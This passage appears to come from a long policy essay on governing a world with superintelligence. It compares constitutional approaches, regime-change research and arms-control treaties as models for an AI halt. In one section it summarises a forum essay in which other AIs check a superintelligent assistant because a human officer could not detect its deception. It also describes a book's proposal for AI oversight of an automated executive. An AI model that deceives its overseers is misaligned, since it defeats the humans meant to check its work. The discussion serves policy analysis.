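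They might, but then the proposal depends on a tax authority and a competition regulator strong enough to act against the owners of superintelligence. Most people today can sell their labour. If AI makes labour nearly worthless, people without capital will have almost nothing to sell, and their options will depend on whoever decides the transfers. The market proposal has the advantage of starting from long-tested institutions, but it still needs an account of who would run them.

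### Fixing the outcome or fixing the procedure

Much of this dispute becomes easier if we separate a blueprint, which fixes outcomes such as how people will live or who will own the stars, from a constitution, which fixes how people decide such things. Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill liked the comparison. The Americans who met in Philadelphia in 1787 could have handed the country to one family, but they agreed on procedures that left later generations free to argue.

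A constitution avoids some of Popper's objections. It doesn't need agreement on a final aim, so it can survive a change of ideals, and a good one protects the critics who notice mistakes. But procedures also favour particular outcomes. Until 1808, the 1787 US constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and barred any amendment to that clause. Charbel Raphael offers the United Nations Charter in a comment as a precedent for shared values without uniformity, but it gives five countries a veto that can't be removed without their consent.

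Popper's point about knowledge still applies too. The delegates in Philadelphia had seen a decade of state constitutions and the failure of an earlier federal one. Nobody has tried out a constitution for a world with superintelligence, so writing one in a single conference would be a large experiment, even if the constitution set only procedures.

The loosest proposed constitution is probably Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities each pursue their own ideal and anyone may leave. Ramsahoye considers it the closest thing to a consensus among groups that think about life after AGI. It prescribes hardly any outcomes, but someone has to protect the right to leave, and a community with its own superintelligence could be hard to leave if its leaders wanted people to stay.

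MacAskill's remedy for bad rules is to make them expire. *How to Make the Future Better* cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. An AI-era law could even expire after a set amount of computation, since a great deal might happen in one calendar year. Expiry would protect people from a constitution that AIs enforced forever, but it would also mean that good laws could lapse. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, a law that needed five renewals in a century would have a 59% chance of passing them all (0.9⁵), which is too low for a ban on dangerous training. It might be better for grants of power to expire by default and for bans on irreversible acts to stay until someone votes to lift them.

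One reader wanted viatopia "all the way down", with society never settling on a final answer. Philosophy Now's *The Open Society Revisited* makes a related point about Plato's ideal state, which can't improve and so can only get worse. If the reader is right, viatopia is itself an end state, and its constitution would have to last indefinitely. Another reader thought it was utopian to suppose that "we" could agree on such a thing. That seems too pessimistic about agreeing on procedures, since people with very different values do live under common constitutions, but it's a fair warning to anyone who expects discussion alone to produce agreement.

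### Two attempts at a working society

*What Success Might Look Like*, a forum essay, assumes that researchers have solved alignment and then describes a morning at a superintelligence company. Alice, the chief executive, can't follow her company's research, so her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night turning it into demonstrations she can understand. She makes the main decisions. AIs from another company check Bob's work, and a human liaison officer called Charlie questions him. Charlie couldn't catch a superintelligence that meant to deceive him, so the essay relies on other AIs to detect deception and on training that makes Bob want human approval.

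In the essay, a human-led international institution sets the rules for nearly all powerful AIs. Some rules are strict laws, such as never making a dangerous pathogen, and others are guidelines, such as being kind. Users can personalise their AIs but can't override the laws, and people can change the AIs' goals later. The essay therefore specifies a rule-maker, a way of getting the rules into the AIs, and several layers of checking, all of which viatopia lacks.

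It also describes how the system could fail. If Alice stopped paying attention, the AIs would keep doing good work for a long time, but if everyone in her position stopped, the system would eventually break down. That is a weak basis for stability, because people wouldn't see any harm from neglect until late. The essay is vaguer about politics. Only a few countries have real power, and they begin with rules that respect one another's security, but the essay doesn't explain how they would vote or who is at the top of the human chain of command.

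*Liberty by Design*, an online book, also sets alignment aside and is about how a democracy could stay free once machines run its government. Like Ball, it warns of losing the people who can refuse orders, and it adds that automation would remove the employees who leak evidence of crimes. The book proposes that legislatures and courts use their own AI to oversee an automated executive, with humans still in charge of each branch. It recommends that the designers of such a government assume voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and that democracy has to survive it.

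That is a much sharper test than "sufficient stability". It is also close to Popper's question of how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, which he thought should replace "who should rule?". Because the book starts from existing branches of government, a country could try its ideas in pieces. A parliament could use AI to audit one ministry, see what the auditors missed, and then extend the system.

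The two sketches assume very different worlds. In Alice's, no country feels threatened and nobody is planning a war. *Liberty by Design* recommends that the United States treat its race with China as existential while looking for ways to wind it down. Governments in such a race tend to cite secrecy as a reason to withhold information, and the legislature's AIs would need access to the military systems that the executive would most want to hide.

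## How far the record of regime change carries over to AI

Nobody has lived in a viatopia or under a government like the one in *Liberty by Design*, so evidence about what follows success has to come from other fields. Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan suggest that a strategy can reach its first goal and then fail because nobody prepared properly for the next stage. But three notorious failures are a poor sample. Outsiders who topple governments might fail however carefully they plan, and then AI strategists would have little to learn from how these interventions were planned. The comparison with AI is also this report's own, so critics haven't yet tested it.

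### Two centuries of toppled governments

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), the political scientists Jonathan Monten and Alexander Downes (not the Downes who criticised OpenAI's limits) examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one government removed another country's leader by force or threat. Interveners may pick countries where democracy was unlikely anyway, so they compared the targets with similar countries where no such intervention had happened. On average, the targets became little more democratic than the others. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

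Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, distinguishes between changing a leader and changing institutions. Replacing the leader alone, as in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973, was least likely to lead to democracy. Interveners who sponsored elections and built institutions did better, but only where the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous or had been a democracy before. Poor, weak states are the easiest to overthrow but also the hardest to turn into democracies.

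The evidence on building institutions is less settled than this suggests. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that institution building is associated with more democracy across the full data set of 107 regime changes since 1816. When Monten and Downes compare only similar countries, the link weakens, and chance alone would produce one that strong about one time in ten. Peceny also questions the choice of cases, because the data leave out foreign interventions that settled civil wars, as in Bosnia, and some of those went well. The data also leave out failed attempts to overthrow a government, and including them would lower the average.

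Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers about 120 cases up to 2011 and looks at violence as well as democracy. According to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which Downes co-directs, the book finds that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and doesn't reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and the target. Farrell's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011) quotes an earlier figure from Downes that over 40% of target states have a civil war within ten years. Some of those states would have had one anyway, so regime change doesn't account for the whole 40%.

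Downes gives two main reasons for the violence. The first is that invasion can break up the defeated army and scatter armed men who have lost their jobs. The second is that a leader whom foreigners install has to satisfy the foreign patron and the people at home, who often want opposite things. Better planning could have helped with the first problem in Iraq, where the occupiers might have paid the soldiers and called some of them back. Planning can't do much about the second, because the conflict of interest comes from the intervention itself.

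### Soldiers, money and time

RAND's researchers are more hopeful. Dobbins (2003), in *America’s Role in Nation-Building*, compared seven American-led operations, from Germany and Japan to Afghanistan. He accepted that wealth, homogeneity and earlier experience of democracy help, but thought the most important factor interveners control was effort, measured in time, people and money. Per inhabitant, the United States and its allies had put 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops into Kosovo as into Afghanistan. No attempt to impose democracy had succeeded in under five years.

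Seven cases can't show that effort caused success. Governments may spend more where they expect to succeed, and filling Kosovo with soldiers is much cheaper than filling Afghanistan. Japan also doesn't fit the pattern well, because it received less aid per person than Haiti, where the operation failed.

RAND later studied 24 stabilization campaigns, including some led by the UN and the European Union, and found that most eventually produced a lasting peace. Success appeared unrelated to how rich, democratic or homogeneous the country had been, which seems to contradict Monten and Downes. But keeping the peace is easier than building a democracy, and with only 24 cases, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 would not normally count as statistically significant. The successes differed from the failures in whether neighbouring governments had agreed not to interfere and whether the rival factions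 had a share of power.

| Study | Cases | Measure of success | What went with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monten and Downes | 70 regime changes in the twentieth century | Democracy | Wealth, homogeneity, earlier democracy |
| Dobbins | 7 American-led operations since 1945 | Democracy and economic growth | Troops, money, time |
| RAND's review of campaigns | 24 stabilization campaigns | Lasting peace | Neighbours' consent, power-sharing |
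| RAND's review of interventions | 145 American interventions since 1898 | The interveners' own objectives | Planning, nonmilitary resources, ground forces |

Only the largest of these studies, RAND's, gives planning a prominent place. RAND calls planning before an intervention critical. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States achieved about 63% of its political objectives in the 145 interventions RAND studied. But many of those interventions weren't attempts to overthrow a government, and researchers who know how an operation ended may find it hard to judge its planning fairly.

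On this evidence, poor planning explains some of the failures but probably not most. Planners may do the most good when deciding whom to include. The Bonn conference wrote a careful timetable for Afghanistan but left out the Taliban, and Pakistan went on sheltering them, so the plan met neither of RAND's two conditions for a lasting peace.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan became stable democracies after American planners had spent years preparing to occupy them. The US Army published a manual on military government in July 1940, seventeen months before the country entered the war. In 1942 the Army opened a school for military governors at the University of Virginia, which by the following year could graduate 175 officers every twelve weeks (Oehrig, *Civil Affairs in World War II*). A new division of the General Staff had to make sure that every plan to occupy territory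 included a plan to govern it. In the Army's official history, *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946* (1975), Ziemke considers the early work on doctrine and training in some ways more significant than the detailed plans that came later.

Planning for Japan began even longer before the occupation. *A Separate Peace?* (Barnes, 2020) traces it to a secret project that the State Department and the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy institute, started in 1939. The State Department set the long-term political aims, and the War and Navy Departments planned the invasion and security. By the end they had a single set of approved documents, which the planners of the 2003 Iraq invasion never had.

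In *Post-Conquest Civil Affairs*, the military historian Correlli Barnett (2005) argues that early preparation made the Allied occupation of Germany more successful than the American occupation of Iraq. The British founded their civil affairs branch in March 1941, while the American office for Iraq opened about two months before the invasion. The Allies quickly restored order in Germany even though bombing had wrecked it, but the Americans failed to do so in Iraq, which the war had damaged much less.

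But the plans for Germany were wrong about a great deal. A British and American staff worked on them for two and a half years, and HistoryNet reports that the troops still found the country in far worse condition than anyone had planned for. American intelligence expected a Nazi guerrilla army of 40,000 or more, which the Heritage Foundation's *Post-Conflict Operations from Europe to Iraq* calls wildly inaccurate. Barnes concludes that the planners for both Japan and Iraq failed to predict conditions on the ground.

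The planners did better with practical tasks. Their occupation plan, Operation Eclipse, correctly predicted most of what the occupying units would have to do, according to History News Network. Governments did much worse at deciding what Germany should become. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, wanted to break up Germany's industry and turn it into a farming country, while Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned that 30 million people would starve. In 1944 Roosevelt had the army's occupation handbook recalled and made harsher (HistoryNet).

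The first directive for the American occupation, JCS 1067, followed in April 1945. It told the commander to take no steps "looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany" and to keep living standards from rising above those in neighbouring countries (*Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces*, 1945, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images). The occupiers also purged Nazis from their posts. Oehrig reports that this barred 2.5% of the population from anything but manual labour, a far larger share than the purge in Iraq affected. Purging officials therefore doesn't always lead to an insurgency, though Barnes notes that the occupiers later had to roll back the purges in Germany, Japan and Iraq.

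In April 1947 George Marshall, by then secretary of state, told Americans that "the patient is sinking while the doctors deliberate". That July, Washington replaced the directive. The new one said that an orderly and prosperous Europe needed "a stable and productive Germany", as summarised for American officials in Germany in USFET's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947). Some reforms were still slow. American experts had proposed an urgent currency reform in May 1946, but it didn't happen until June 1948, as History News Network's *Fixing Germany Wasn't Easy Either* recounts.

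The first economic policy for Germany lasted a little over two years and was mostly a mistake, but it didn't ruin the occupation. JCS 1067 stated that it was not an "ultimate statement" of policy, which made it easier to replace. More importantly, the occupiers were still in control when they changed their minds. Germany had surrendered unconditionally, its people were exhausted, and few people attacked the troops. In Iraq, an insurgency began to develop within weeks, so mistakes did a lot of damage before anybody could correct them.

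Favourable conditions mattered too. Barnes cites the historian Chalmers Johnson's argument that Japan's postwar success owed much more to its prewar institutions than to seven years of occupation. Japan already had a parliament, an experienced civil service and universal male suffrage, and the Americans governed mostly through the existing ministries. But the occupiers' aims also made a great difference. The Soviet zone of Germany had been about as rich and homogeneous as the western zones and had lived under the same Weimar democracy, yet it became a dictatorship that lasted forty years.

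Two cases, Germany and Japan, are too few to show precisely how much credit belongs to favourable conditions and how much to planning. I think favourable conditions gave the occupiers time, planning gave them trained people, and they needed both to correct their mistakes. Dobbins observes that the Americans still had troops in both countries more than fifty years later, because two disarmed democracies needed someone to defend them. That makes the two countries weaker models of a clean handover.

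### Failures get the inquiries

Much of what we know about the planning for Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan comes from official investigations, and governments seldom investigate operations that went well. If the occupation of Iraq had succeeded, hardly anyone would have asked why an officer who requested guidance on ten matters got no reply.

Inquiries into failed operations can make poor planning look more important than it is. Suppose investigators find serious planning mistakes behind 90% of failures. If equally determined investigators would find them behind 80% of successes, then learning that an operation had such mistakes should raise your estimate of its chance of failure only from 50% to 53%. If they would find them behind just 30% of successes, your estimate should rise from 50% to 75%. The inquiries don't measure how common these mistakes are among successes.

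Unlike most successes, the occupation of Germany has been studied by historians as closely as most failures. Ziemke's history has chapter sections called "The Season of Despair" and "The Army in Disarray", so even a successful operation can produce plenty of material for a damning report. This is a reason to distrust long lists of errors and pay more attention to what separated Germany from Iraq, such as a surrender, enough troops, and time to change course.

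### What AI strategies have in common with regime change

Many AI strategies aim first for a dramatic event, such as a treaty signing or a company's announcement that it has built aligned superintelligence. Such an event would be as easy to recognise as the fall of Saddam Hussein's statue in Baghdad. The work that follows is slow and dull, and it needs different people. Campaigners who can win a vote for a pause may not know how to inspect a data centre, just as soldiers who could defeat an army were not trained to run a ministry.

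Governments still find it easier to plan military interventions than the political transitions that follow. After the American military operation in Venezuela in January 2026, Schadlow (2026), in *Been There, Done That*, noted that Donald Trump's statements alternated between a long involvement and a quick exit. She warned that military interventions do not "naturally evolve into successful political transitions". MIRI's draft agreement similarly devotes far more text to the halt than to what follows it.

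AI safety strategies also resemble plans for regime change in their optimistic assumptions about the aftermath. The resemblance is closest when those assumptions depend on one another, as they did for the Iraqi police, army and ministries. Supporters of a long halt count on better alignment research, wiser successors and calm negotiations about how to resume. All of these depend on the halt lasting, so they are likely to fail together if it collapses.

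Coalitions that agree only on the first step, such as Libya's rebels and the signatories of the 2025 statement, are common in both regime change and AI safety. A broad coalition is often the only way to get started, but its members should expect to become rivals once they have won.

Downes's two mechanisms also have rough counterparts in an AI halt. An American president who let Chinese inspectors into data centres would have to satisfy both Beijing and American voters, and might lose the next election to someone who promised to expel the inspectors. A halt would also put some highly skilled researchers out of work, and a few of them might accept offers from a secret project. To address a similar risk, the United States, Europe and Japan funded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Governments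 could likewise pay AI researchers who lost their jobs in a halt to work on alignment.

Even the paradox about weak states may carry over. A halt is easiest to impose early, while few companies and voters depend on advanced AI. But an early halt starts when researchers know least about making AI safe, so the halt probably has to last longer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that an AI treaty or a pause would leave existing governments in place. They would still collect taxes, pay the police and run the courts. Nobody settled who would keep order in the streets before the invasion of Iraq, but that question mostly wouldn't arise here. An AI halt is more likely to fail quietly, through evasion, lobbying or a regulator that loses interest, than through public disorder.

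The parties to an AI treaty may also consent to it, unlike Saddam Hussein, who did not negotiate his removal. China and the United States could each refuse to sign until they were satisfied with the rules. That is much closer to the power-sharing that went with lasting peace in RAND's cases. Most proposals, though, would not require everyone's consent. Companies would have to obey whether they agreed or not, and MIRI's draft would allow the bombing of data centres in a state that never signed.

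A halt may also be reversible. Congress can repeal a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have restored Gaddafi's state in 2012. The overhang limits this advantage, because lifting a halt after ten years does not return the world to where it started.

The last difference is that a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it, which makes AI the harder case. The United States had two years to notice that its policy in Germany was wrong, and Iraq still exists despite everything that went wrong there. Because even the worst cases of regime change allowed a second attempt, that record can make planners too relaxed about AI.

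The comparison with regime change is fairly loose for a national pause that Congress can lift. It is much closer for a race in which one company or coalition gains power over countries that never agreed to it. The happier ending of *AI 2027* even includes an AI-assisted regime change in China. Monten and Downes give little reason to expect that to go smoothly, although none of the interveners in their seventy cases had help from a superintelligence.

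### Arms control as a rival comparison

Arms control is the more natural comparison for a pause or a treaty, because it also involves governments that stay in power, accept limits and check on one another. Some agreements have lasted for decades, while others ended as soon as one large party lost interest.

| Agreement | In force | Lifespan | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 years | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
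| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018, when the United States left | Just over 2 years | Iran started to exceed the limits in 2019, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| New START, limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | February 2011 to February 2026 | 15 years | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired after its only permitted extension |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since April 1997 | 29 years so far | Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023 |
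| Montreal Protocol, phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Since January 1989 | Nearly 38 years so far | Every UN member has joined |

The five agreements have had three endings in about 116 combined years of operation, or 2.6% a year. That rate is close to the 3% used earlier as an illustration and well below the 6.7% implied by the Plan A team member's estimate. This is only a rough check, because five famous agreements aren't a random sample and New START ended on the date its negotiators had chosen.

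How the three broken or expired agreements ended may be more useful than the average. All three depended heavily on the United States and one rival. The United States left the Iran deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so good verification didn't save the deal. American officials gave China's growing missile force as another reason to leave the INF Treaty, which China had never joined. A two-country AI agreement would be exposed to both a change of government in Washington and a third country catching up.

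The two lasting agreements have many members and permanent institutions, but they also succeeded because states tend to sign and keep agreements that require them to give up little. The great powers had found chemical weapons of limited use, and manufacturers soon had substitutes for the chemicals that destroyed ozone. Giving up superintelligence would seem a much greater sacrifice to a government that expected to control it. Narrow AI for medicine or transport could be a partial substitute, which is a good reason to exempt it from a halt, but it wouldn't offer the same military advantage.

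The Chemical Weapons Convention has also survived serious violations. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and the other members kept the treaty in force. An AI agreement might not survive a comparable violation, because a single successful secret project could end it.

The design of the Montreal Protocol is worth copying anyway. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries, and the result binds all members without their having to ratify it. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets the United States or China veto any reduction in the compute limits. The protocol also restricts trade with non-members and has a fund that helps poorer members pay to comply, so countries have had reasons to join and to stay.

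Arms control offers less guidance on how a halt should end. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't need an exit condition, because its ban is meant to be permanent. Most supporters of an AI halt do want to build the dangerous technology eventually. The Berg letter on recombinant DNA may be the closer precedent for that stage, because its signatories planned the next step in advance.
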